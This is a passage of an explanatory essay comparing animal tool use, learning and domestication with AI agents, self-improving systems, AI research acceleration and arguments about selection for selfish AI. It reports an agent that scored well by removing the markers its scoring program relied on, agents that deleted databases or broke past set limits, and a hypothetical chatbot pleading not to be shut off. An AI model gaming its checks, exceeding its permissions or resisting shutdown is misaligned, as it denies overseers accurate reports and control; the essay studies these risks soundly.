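The best evidence of flexible tool use in a farm animal comes from one cow, Veronika, a 13-year-old Swiss Brown kept as a family pet in the Austrian village of Nötsch. She began picking up sticks to scratch herself at about age three. Her owner, Witgar Wiegele, remembers her as very clumsy at first, according to Popular Science's *Veronika the Cow shocks scientists by using a tool*. Alice Auersperg, a biologist at the University of Veterinary Medicine Vienna, saw a video of her and went to test her with Antonio Osuna-Mascaró. They published the results in January 2026.

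In each trial, Osuna-Mascaró laid a deck brush on the ground in front of Veronika, with the bristles pointing left or right at random. He recorded which end she used and where she scratched, according to Vetmeduni's *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*. Over 70 trials in seven sessions, he counted 76 uses. He told DW in *Meet Veronika, the clever cow with tools to scratch herself* (2026) that she used the bristled end 2.5 times as often as the handle. That works out to about 54 uses of the bristled end and 22 of the handle.

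The researchers first took Veronika's use of the handle for a mistake, but then noticed a pattern. She scrubbed her back and other firm areas with the bristles, in long strokes, and used the handle on her udder, belly and navel, with gentle pushes. The brush was placed randomly, so this pattern would not have appeared if she had simply grabbed the nearer end. Leslie (2026) points out in *We Didn't Even Think About Looking* that she also had to choose an end in advance, because she could not change her grip once the brush was between her jaws. Until then, only humans and chimpanzees had been convincingly shown to use different features of one object for different purposes.

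The test shows that Veronika chose well, but not how she came to do so. She had practised for about ten years and may have learned by trial and error that rough things hurt her udder. Researchers could learn more by giving her an unfamiliar object with one rough end and one smooth end and recording only her first choice.

Using a tool on one's own body is also considered simpler than using it on something else. A cow can feel at once whether the brush is scratching the right spot. An animal that rakes in food has to watch the stick, the food and perhaps obstacles. Colbourne and colleagues describe two studies in which great apes moved food through an upright maze that contained traps. Among apes new to such tasks, those that could use their fingers learned to avoid the traps, but only a few of those that had to use a stick did.

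### Horses and the problem of missing reports

Some horses use tools on things other than themselves. Krueger, Trager and colleagues (2022), in *Tool Use in Horses*, invited owners of horses, mules and donkeys to report unusual behaviour between 2012 and 2021, and searched YouTube and Facebook for videos. They gathered 635 reports describing 1,014 behaviours, 20 of which looked like tool use. Three raters agreed that 13 of these were clear cases, in 12 horses and a mule.

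Krueger and colleagues rejected one case because the animal's owner had trained it, and another because the animal's repetitive scraping may have been a sign of poor welfare. In the other five rejected cases, the object was still attached to something. The researchers used an older definition that counts only loose objects as tools, so some of those five might have qualified under Shumaker's definition.

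In seven of the 13 clear cases, the animal used the tool to get food, as when a horse scraped hay within reach. Four cases were social, such as one in which a horse groomed another with a brush. One horse scratched its belly with a stick, and another threw a halter when it wanted to go out. In 12 of the 13 cases, the tool use matched a restriction in how people kept the animal. Those with limited access to feed mostly used tools to get food, and those with limited company used them socially.

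Restrictions may therefore encourage horses to invent uses for objects. But Krueger and colleagues had no data on how many horses lived under similar restrictions and never used tools. They also suspect that owners miss some cases, since a horse that uses a tool to escape may do so when nobody is around. Other owners may have accidentally trained the behaviour by giving the horse attention. The researchers call their findings provisional.

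Veronika's history seems to support the opposite explanation, since Auersperg and Osuna-Mascaró attribute her tool use to her long life in an open meadow with plenty of things to handle. But the two explanations are compatible, because a tool is useful to an animal that has a suitable object within reach and wants something it can't get with its body alone. Both the horses and Veronika had sticks and something they couldn't reach, which was hay for the horses and itches for Veronika.

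Tool use in all these animals also went unrecorded until somebody noticed it. People have lived with cattle for at least 10,000 years, and there are now about 1.5 billion of them. Yet scientists know more about tool use by exotic animals on remote islands, Osuna-Mascaró says in Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence*. The lack of reports about cattle was weak evidence that they couldn't use tools, because hardly anyone had looked. Even a deliberate search can miss a rare behaviour. If one cow in a thousand used tools, a random sample of 100 cows would include no tool users about 90 per cent of the time.

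Auersperg does not consider Veronika a "bovine Einstein". Online videos show other cattle doing similar things, including Brahman bulls, whose ancestors separated from hers perhaps two million years ago. But a video alone can mislead. Colbourne and colleagues criticise a widely publicised claim that puffins scratch themselves with sticks, which rested on two sightings and an 11-second clip in which the stick touched the bird for less than a second, possibly by accident. The evidence for Veronika is stronger because the researchers changed the position of the brush and measured what she did. Christian Nawroth, an animal behaviour researcher, pointed out this strength to Science Media Centre Spain.

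### How an agent uses a tool

Suppose that somebody asks an agent for the price of 391 chairs at 47 euros each. The agent can get the answer as follows:

1. The program around the model gives it the question and a description of each available tool, including what the tool does and what input it needs.
2. The model writes a request in a fixed format. It names the calculator and gives the input 391 × 47.
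3. The program recognises the request, checks that the agent has permission to use the calculator, and runs it.
4. The program adds the result, 18,377, to the model's text.
5. The model reads the longer text and either answers the question or writes another request, which sends the program back to step 3.

*AgentBound* (2025) describes the same loop for search engines, file systems and programs that run code. Whether the task is a sum or a bank transfer, the model writes a few lines of text and the surrounding program carries out the action. That program can also block a request or hold it for a person's approval, so step 3 is a natural place to impose limits, although not every agent has such a check.

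The tool descriptions are in ordinary language, so an agent can often use a new tool as soon as it has read its description, whereas Veronika had to practise with sticks for years.

Many developers now connect tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that lets different agents use the same tool. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, examined 177,436 public tools made for this standard between November 2024 and February 2026. Some only let an agent read or analyse data, while "action" tools let it change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or steering a drone. Over this period, action tools rose from 27 to 65 per cent of estimated use. The estimate is based on downloads, which do not measure how often agents used each tool. Most action tools supported work with moderate stakes, such as editing files, but tools for financial transactions were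 growing fast.

### Tools that agents write for themselves

An agent that can run code can also make tools. If it has no tool for finding invoices that a company has paid twice, it can write one. It can then save the program, and any other agent with access to the file can use it at once. Veronika can't pass on her technique this way, so another cow would have to learn it for itself.

Sharing makes it worthwhile to build tools that a single user would not bother to build. If a program takes an hour to write and saves two minutes each time, one agent must use it 30 times to recover the hour. If a thousand agents each use it once, they save more than 33 hours in total, although a mistake in the program spreads just as easily.

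Agents already help make many of the tools that other agents use. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of the new tool packages published in January 2025, and in 62 per cent of those published in February 2026. People may still have decided what most of these tools should do. But Stein warns that once agents build tools for other agents, the number of human programmers no longer limits how many tools appear, and people may lose track of them. Some agents also rewrite the programs that run them, which changes the agent itself as well as the tools it can use.

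Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem that shows how much an agent can do with good tools. Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Programmers usually look for faults in such code by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of varied inputs and watching for a crash. Fuzzing cannot try every input, since there are more than 10^240 possible inputs that are just 100 bytes long. A proof can cover them all, just as algebra can show that any two odd numbers add up to an even one without checking every pair.

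A proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules, makes this practical. Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction* that it suits language models because if a model invents a step that does not follow, the checker rejects the proof and the agent has to try again. The agent can therefore make many mistakes and still produce a proof that people can trust.

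Claude wrote 180 million lines of proofs, or nearly 1.5 million per library, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). Experts had needed about 20 person-years to verify just seL4, the core of an operating system. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years and fixed some before proving the code safe.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 places where fuzzing tests feed data into the code, for inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of a computer. They show that the tested code will not crash under those conditions, but not that it gives the right answers. Proof checking is also an unusually favourable case, because the tool catches the agent's errors. A web search can return false statements as well as true ones, and the agent has to judge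 which are which.

### Mouths and permissions

A cow's body and surroundings limit its use of tools. Veronika can hold things only with her mouth, and she can use only what she finds in the meadow or what people bring her. An agent's main limits are the permissions and connections that people give it. Without any, even a very capable model can act only by influencing the people who read its text.

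These limits can be hard to see from a list of tools. In Stein's example, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive files through a tool made for that purpose, through a web browser if it has the user's password, or by running code if it has the right access key. Removing the Google Drive tool would therefore not be enough to protect the files. Some agents have deleted live databases or exposed patient records by mistake, because their tools allowed it. Others have got past limits that people set, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

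The limits on an agent's tool use can also change quickly. A cow's lack of hands permanently restricts the tools it can use, but a user can connect an agent to a bank account in minutes. A safety assessment written for an agent that could only read documents would then be out of date, even though the model had not changed.

### Robots with physical tools

Robots have to hold and position their tools, whereas a software agent can call a calculator without doing either. Once a robot grips a screwdriver, it has to control the tip as well as its own hand, and it may not be able to sense directly what the tip is touching. The tool can also slip or bend. *Robot tool use*, a 2023 survey, distinguishes between a robot programmed to cut pizza with one particular knife and a robot that learns to adjust its movements to different knives.

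Language models have made it easier for robots to choose a tool. In 2023, Google DeepMind's RT-2 system picked out a rock when asked for something that could serve as an improvised hammer. Robots can become good with equipment they have practised on, but using an unfamiliar tool skilfully at the first attempt remains much harder for them. Physical Intelligence's robots had already tidied unfamiliar homes, but the one it showed making espresso on a professional machine in late 2025 had learned the job from demonstrations, human corrections and its own attempts.

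A software agent can sometimes do physical work without a robot, either by operating instruments or by paying people to do the work. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cites research on agents that operate atomic force microscopes, which examine a surface by running a very fine tip over it, and a study of a marketplace where AI agents hire people.

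## Self-modification, learning and copying

An agent that can write software can also rewrite the program that runs it. No animal can do this to its own brain, and many people who expect AI to become dangerous quickly are thinking of this difference. Their argument is easier to assess if we separate self-rewriting from four other ways that animals or AI systems change or multiply.

| Process | Dog | AI system in late 2026 | Who decides |
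|---|---|---|---|
| Learning within a life | Yes, from puppyhood to old age, sometimes after a single experience | Only through notes and the text in front of it, once released | Owners and chance for the dog; users and the agent for the AI |
| Change by breeding | Yes, at about two years per generation | No, but developers keep the better of several versions and release new ones every few months | Breeders; developers |
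| Copying | Genes only, by cloning, which takes months | Yes, complete with everything it has learned, in minutes or hours | Whoever pays for the clone; whoever holds the weights |
| Editing its own program or weights | No | Its program, in minutes to weeks; its weights, mostly in small experiments | Researchers, who set the limits and the tests |
| Helping to build its successor | No | Yes, every day at the leading companies | The companies |

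A dog's brain changes when it learns, because experience strengthens some connections between neurons and weakens others. This is ordinary learning rather than self-modification, since the dog can't choose which connections change or alter the rules that govern those changes. A dog comes closest to directing its own learning when it seeks out practice, as puppies do in play.

Breeding can change how animals learn, but it passes on only what is in the genes. A collie's puppies may inherit a talent for herding, though they inherit nothing that it learned in eight years of working sheep. AI developers can pass on learned skills by training a new model on answers that an older one wrote.

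### Learning after release

Dogs can learn a word quickly and remember it. Rico, the border collie who fetched the one toy he did not know, was tested four weeks later on toys whose names he had heard in only one such trial. He picked the right toy in three of six tests, from a group that included both familiar and completely new toys. Another border collie, Chaser, learned the names of 1,022 objects over three years of training with the psychologist John Pilley, and she remembered the old names as she learned new ones.

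A released language model normally can't retain what it learns from use, because its weights are fixed. It loses what it worked out in one session unless the program around it has saved the text.

An agent that discovers that a company's database rejects American-format dates can write this in a file, which the surrounding program can add to the model's text at the start of the next job. GPT-6 Astra became much better at unfamiliar games when it kept its earlier reasoning as well as its notes. People can read and correct an agent's notes, but not a dog's memory. However, notes take up room in the text a model can handle at once. They also suit facts better than skills; for example, a person can't learn to ride a bicycle just by reading a good description of it.

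Developers could keep training a model after its release, but new training tends to damage what the model already knows, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. An example with a single weight shows the cause. Suppose an old task works best when the weight is 1 and a new task when it is 3, and the error on each task is the square of the weight's distance from the best value for that task. Training on the new task alone moves the weight to 3, which leaves an error of 4 on the old task. Training on both together moves it to 2, with an error of 1 on each. A real network has billions of weights and can usually find values that suit both tasks, but only if the training still includes the old examples.

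Mammals seem to avoid this problem. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that the hippocampus stores new experiences fast and then replays them, so that the rest of the brain can absorb them gradually among older ones. The sequences of activity in a resting rat's hippocampus fit this idea well.

Fixed weights also help with safety, but only partly. A model tested for dangerous behaviour in June can still be running on the same weights in September, whereas a dog that passes a temperament test as a puppy may bite at the age of five. However, the same model can behave differently if it is given different notes or tools.

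### Models that write their own lessons

*Self-adapting language models* tackle the problem directly. In this approach, which Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, call SEAL, a model writes the material for its own further training. It works in two loops. In the inner loop:

1. The model reads a passage, such as an encyclopedia article.
2. It writes a "self-edit", which in this case is a list of statements that follow from the passage.
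3. A training program adjusts the model's weights to fit those statements.
4. The changed model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.

The outer loop uses reinforcement learning. For each passage, the model writes five self-edits, and the program rewards the one that led to the best answers, so the model gradually learns to write self-edits that are good to learn from. Zweiger and colleagues compare this to a student rewriting lecture notes before an exam.

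They tried it on a fairly small model, Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the percentage of questions it answered correctly.

| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's own notes, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by the much larger GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
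| The passage and the model's own notes, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the bare passage hardly helped, so nearly all the improvement came from how the material was rewritten. In a second experiment, an even smaller model chose settings for its own training on visual puzzles, and 72.5 per cent of its self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20 per cent before reinforcement learning. But that test had only eight puzzles, all selected because they were solvable, and the model solved every one when it was trained with settings designed by people.

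As Zweiger and colleagues gave the system new passages, it still gradually forgot earlier ones, though its accuracy on them did not collapse. It was also slow. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so two rounds of 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage, would take four to six hours if run one after another. Every passage also came with questions that someone else had prepared, which an agent at work seldom has.

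*Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, a follow-up from January 2026, notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system. But in both studies the model supplied only training data and settings, which a fixed procedure used to produce new weights. As of late 2026, this kind of continual learning is still mostly a research topic, and commercial models normally gain lasting knowledge in their weights only when the developer trains a new version.

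### Agents that rewrite their own programs

An agent can edit the program around the model more easily than the model itself, because the program is ordinary code that people can read and test. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite any part of itself once it had proved that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are almost never available. For example, a new search tool may help an agent or confuse it, and nobody can tell which without trying it.

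Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, therefore replaced proof with trial. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at programming tasks and proposes an improvement.
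3. It writes the improvement into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent tries a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

When choosing a parent, the system favours agents that score well and have few offspring. In a simplified version, an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent with a score of 40 and seven offspring gets 5, and one with a score of 30 and no offspring gets 30, so the system is six times as likely to pick the weaker but unexplored agent. Weaker agents are worth exploring because a change that lowers the score may make a later improvement possible. The best agent's ancestors included two that had scored worse than their own parents.

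After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. On a second test, which covered several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had given themselves finer editing tools and had started to make several attempts at a task and pick the best. Gains were smaller when the original agent made all the changes or when the system kept only its latest version, so both the self-editing and the archive of earlier versions contributed.

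The improvements also worked when the program ran on a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is newer than the model used in the experiment, the original program scored 19 per cent and the evolved program scored 59.5 per cent. A dog can't transfer its learned habits to a more capable brain in this way.

The system could not change the model's weights, the rules for choosing parents or the tests. One run took about two weeks, and the result roughly equalled the best open-source agents that people had designed, but not the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes with time limits and found no harmful behaviour in the agents. However, Sakana AI, the Tokyo company that took part in the project, reported that in a side experiment on reducing false statements, an agent got a high score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect such statements.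 This is a good reason to keep the tests out of the agent's reach.

Later systems have loosened some of these limits. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) surveys several, including the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which edits its own program, mainly its tools, while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the Gödel Agent and a 2026 system called Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that produces the edits, which the Darwin Gödel Machine left partly fixed. An error in that procedure could affect every later version, which makes outside tests more important.

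### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves other programs but does not modify its own code. It still belongs in the comparison because some of the programs it has improved are used to train Gemini, the family of models it runs on. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that a programmer first supplies instructions, starting code and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each candidate. Language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores them, and the best go into a database from which the next round starts.

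AlphaEvolve used this method to speed up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 per cent, which cut total training time by 1 per cent, according to Google DeepMind (2025). Google Cloud adds that AlphaEvolve's improvements to job scheduling recover an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources worldwide.

The gap between 23 per cent and 1 per cent also illustrates a general limit. If a step takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of:

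1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ s)

AlphaEvolve made one step of training 1.23 times as fast, which shortened training by 1 per cent. That step must have taken up about 5 per cent of the training time, so even eliminating it would have shortened training by only about 5 per cent.

People also had to do a lot of work to support the system. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how a Google team used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small detectors that read a model's internal activity. The team first ran AlphaEvolve briefly and found that results lagged on measures it had not been set to improve. They fixed the cause and ran it again for longer. Dog breeders can have the same problem when they select only for looks and the dogs develop bad hips.

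### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Individual systems such as AlphaEvolve reveal little about how much AI speeds up AI research as a whole. METR, which measures time horizons, investigated this by having staff work inside Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

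METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give values from 1.1 to 2.9.

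When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was. Another is that competitors tune their models more closely to the tests.

METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. If the growth rate is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the rate without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR also thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

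Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its overall conclusions. The public data alone would support a figure well below two, so a reader who accepts "about twice" is partly trusting METR's judgment of evidence it could not publish.

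Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up in research progress. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain: it gave a central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

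In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thought it already had. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It based this decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

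### The case for a runaway loop

A twofold speed-up would be important but manageable if it stayed at two. But faster research could produce better AI, which would make research faster still. Whether this loop runs away depends on how long each doubling of ability takes compared with the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 per cent as long as the one before, any number of doublings can happen within 60 months. If each takes 10 per cent longer than the last, the tenth alone takes over two years. Doublings get shorter as AI researchers improve, but longer as the easy improvements run out.

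Cotra argues that the effect on researchers must already be much larger than two. Her calculation has three steps.

In the first step, progress comes from more training compute and better methods, and the two growth rates add up. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total to four while compute still contributes one would require methods to contribute three, or three times as much as before. If methods had supplied two-thirds of the old total, they would need to improve 2.5 times as fast. Because the size and cause of the speed-up are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

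The second step is finding better methods, for which researchers need time to think and computers on which to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, a standard formula from economics makes the rate of discovery proportional to the square root of their product. With the same compute, doubling the rate would take four times the labour, and tripling it would take nine times.

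The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find, since several months of faster progress have used up the easy ones. Cotra therefore raises the estimate to perhaps ten times, as though each researcher had ten days for every day outside. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a twelvefold gain, which Cotra finds surprisingly close.

The agreement is weak support. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because METR's earlier research had shown that people struggle to judge such effects. The calculation also assumes that labour and compute matter equally. But if Cotra is roughly right and the gains compound, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She presents this as what the trend would imply and also describes forces that would slow it.

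### Compute, experiments and judgment

Her formula already includes some of those forces. With the same computers, a hundred times as much labour would make discovery only ten times as fast. If researchers can't replace experiments with thought at all, extra labour would add nothing once the computers were in full use.

Coding is also only part of a researcher's job. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, has modelled how much the rest of the work limits progress. Suppose that researchers spend half their time on coding and half on other work that can't be skipped. If AI makes coding ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 1.8 times as fast, by the same formula as for AlphaEvolve. The job can't become more than twice as fast until AI helps with the other half.

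METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is evidence against an early halt, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured models' research judgment, meaning how well they choose experiments and draw conclusions from them. It used eight research tasks, such as selecting training data for a model. To separate judgment from programming skill, the study had the model or person being tested describe each experiment in words, and the same coding agent always carried it out and reported the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, within five days.

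Twenty-four experts took part, at least two for each task, and the best human attempt was the standard. The comparison measured how much computing time a model and the expert each needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.15 to 4.37, so it could match 40 hours of the expert's experiments in about 17. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

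The efficiency of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. This weakens the claim that limited compute will hold AI research back, because a researcher who needs half as many experiments gains as much as one whose chip is twice as fast. The quality of the final results, however, has kept doubling every 14.6 months, with no sign of a recent acceleration. Models now reach an expert's result much sooner, but the margin by which they can beat it isn't growing as fast.

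Jaffe and Sherburn also checked the models' work for new ideas. An AI classifier sorted 540 of their final submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. Neither did about 1,600 experiments from the best attempts. The human submissions contained no real inventions either. Of these, 20 per cent followed a known recipe, 72 per cent combined known parts, and 8 per cent modified a known part. A few days may be too short for models or people to invent much.

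The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any smaller gain. Fable 5.1, one of the leading models, rarely repeated a run. In another test, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, which is usually hidden in real research. The efficiency of two models fell by about half, though with so few tasks the drop could have been due to chance.

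TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problem to work on. Anthropic came closer to testing this by asking models to choose between pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the models did worse than human researchers. Even the humans agreed with the benchmark's answers only about 77 per cent of the time, so good judgment is hard to define as well as to automate. On this evidence, AI can already speed up research by carrying out tasks that researchers set, but people still make most of the decisions about which tasks are worth doing.

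### Copies and shared learning

Scientists in Seoul cloned the first dog, an Afghan hound, in 2005. They put 1,095 embryos into 123 surrogate mothers. Two puppies were born, and one, Snuppy, survived to adulthood. Cloning has become more reliable, and companies now sell it to pet owners. But a clone starts life as a puppy with none of the original's memories or training.

Copying a model's weights produces a second model with all the same skills. A company that has spent months training a model can run thousands of instances of it the day training ends, if it has enough chips. A guide dog takes about two years to raise and train, and when it retires, the school has to train another puppy from the start.

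Copies also let a model learn faster while it is in training. Developers give each copy different text to read. Each works out how its weights should change to reduce its own errors, and the training program applies the average of these changes to all of them:

new weights = old weights − a × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ) ÷ n

Here a is the learning rate, n is the number of copies, and each g is the change in error that one copy calculated for every weight. If a thousand copies each read a different book, every copy ends up with weights that reflect all thousand. Hinton considers this one of the main advantages digital minds have over living ones. He has compared it to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it.

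That comparison fits a model's training better than its use. Once a company has released a model, an instance that solves a problem does not change the weights of other instances. Its solution spreads only if the instance saves it where others can read it or the developer uses it to train a later version. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) proposes a version of the first method, in which groups of agents improve by sharing their experience.

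Animals can pass on skills without copying them directly from one brain to another. A mother cat brings her kittens dead prey at first and live prey when they are older, so they can practise hunting while she is there to catch any that escape. Dogs learn from watching other dogs. But each learner has to build the skill again in its own brain, and much is lost in the process. If an animal dies before any other has learned a skill from it, that skill is lost.

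Because copies are identical, they also share their faults. One dog biting is little evidence that another will, but a trick that makes one instance of a model ignore its instructions will probably work on all the others. The developer can correct the fault once and replace every copy it controls, but it can't replace copies that other people have downloaded. Anyone can download some of the best models from Chinese companies.

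## Domestication as a precedent for controlling AI

A developer can't recall a model that strangers have downloaded, just as a breeder can't recall puppies that have run off into the woods. Control over breeding is what makes a population domestic, and by that standard most AI systems are domestic today, since companies decide which versions to train, keep and release. Several philosophers and AI researchers take this as a reason to expect that AI will stay manageable. Their argument goes roughly like this:

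1. When people choose which animals breed, the animals become tame.
2. People choose which AI systems to keep and develop.
3. So AI systems will tend to become tame.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption, that AI responds to selection in the way animals do.

### Where a drive to dominate comes from

In 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, and that intelligence does not produce it any more than horns do. Among our social ancestors, individuals who fought for survival and rank tended to leave more offspring. AI systems did not evolve under this pressure. According to a passage quoted in *The Selfish Machine*, "intelligence and survival are decoupled" in AI, so people can give the machines any goals.

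Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks AI will soon have such a history. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, relies on three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out, none of which mentions genes:

- Individuals vary. Companies build many different AI systems and adapt them to different jobs.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers base new models on old code, data and methods.
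- Some kinds leave more copies than others. Customers drop the weaker systems, and rivals imitate the stronger ones.

Hendrycks expects the AIs that win out to be selfish, meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second should make more money for its owner. A chatbot that begs its user not to switch it off may last longer than one that doesn't, even if it feels nothing.

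In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. But dog breeding meets them too, and it has mostly produced meek animals. People usually kill a dog that attacks someone, or at least keep it from breeding, so aggression lowers a dog's fitness. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures when nobody chooses which ones survive. Otherwise, the result depends on what the person choosing wants, and AI companies mostly want helpful, obedient systems.

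Hendrycks anticipated this reply. A company that has to keep up with its rivals has little choice about which traits to select, so he sees its decisions as natural selection carried out by people. If it bred selfishness out of its AI agents, it might lose customers to a company that didn't. Boudry and Friederich answer that flying has kept getting safer while airlines compete, because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators enforce standards. They concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well.

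A made-up example shows how much depends on what developers can detect. Suppose that 1 per cent of the agents in use are willing to bend the rules, and that companies copy these agents 10 per cent more often than the others in each generation. After n generations, the ratio of rule-benders to the rest is:

(1 ÷ 99) × 1.1ⁿ

The rule-benders are in the majority after 49 generations. If developers also catch and discard a fraction d of them each generation, the ratio of rule-benders to the rest changes by a factor of 1.1 × (1 − d) per generation, so it shrinks if d is more than about 9 per cent. Catching one rule-bender in ten would therefore be enough to make them rarer, as dog breeders do with unwanted traits, but if developers caught only one in twenty, rule-benders would still spread, as in Hendrycks's scenario.

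### Domestication instead of moral machines

Some researchers hope to build moral machines, AI agents that make ethical decisions much as a good person would. The philosopher Luise Müller thinks this is the wrong goal and looks to domestication instead. A moral person can ask whether a rule is justified and try to change it, but Müller argues that an AI agent can at best learn to comply with it. She calls this lesser ability moral competence, and a well-trained dog has something like it. The dog can live safely among people without understanding why biting the postman is wrong.

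People learned to live with domestic animals by breeding and training them, setting the rules themselves and holding owners liable for damage. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing people, which now seems absurd. Luise Müller proposes treating AI agents much as we treat animals, with stricter rules for those that are more autonomous or look after vulnerable people. Governments can ban a kind of agent that owners can't make safe, as they ban keeping some dangerous animals.

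Much of this would be sensible even if selection didn't make AI tame, because it establishes who is responsible for what an agent does. But it assumes that people can enforce the rules. Luise Müller wrote in the days of GPT-3, when AI agents worked in narrow domains. An owner can restrain a dog partly because the dog understands much less than the owner does about leashes, doors and the law.

### The Russian foxes

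People who say that selection produces tameness usually cite an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began in Siberia in 1959. He and his colleague Lyudmila Trut started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia. They didn't train the foxes and allowed them only brief contact with people, so that any change in temperament would come from breeding.

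To choose which foxes to breed, an experimenter offered each pup food by hand once a month, starting at one month old, while trying to stroke it. When the foxes were about seven months old, the researchers sorted them into three classes. The least tame fled or bit, the middle class tolerated handling but showed no friendliness, and the tamest wagged their tails and whined. By the sixth generation, some foxes were so eager for attention that they whimpered and licked the experimenters like dogs, and the researchers added an "elite" class for them above the other three. Only about 5 per cent of the males and 20 per cent of the females were allowed to breed.

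Elite foxes made up 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation and 35 per cent in the twentieth. By 1999, when Trut described the experiment, the figure was between 70 and 80 per cent.

Geneticists predict the speed of such changes with the breeder's equation:

R = h² × S

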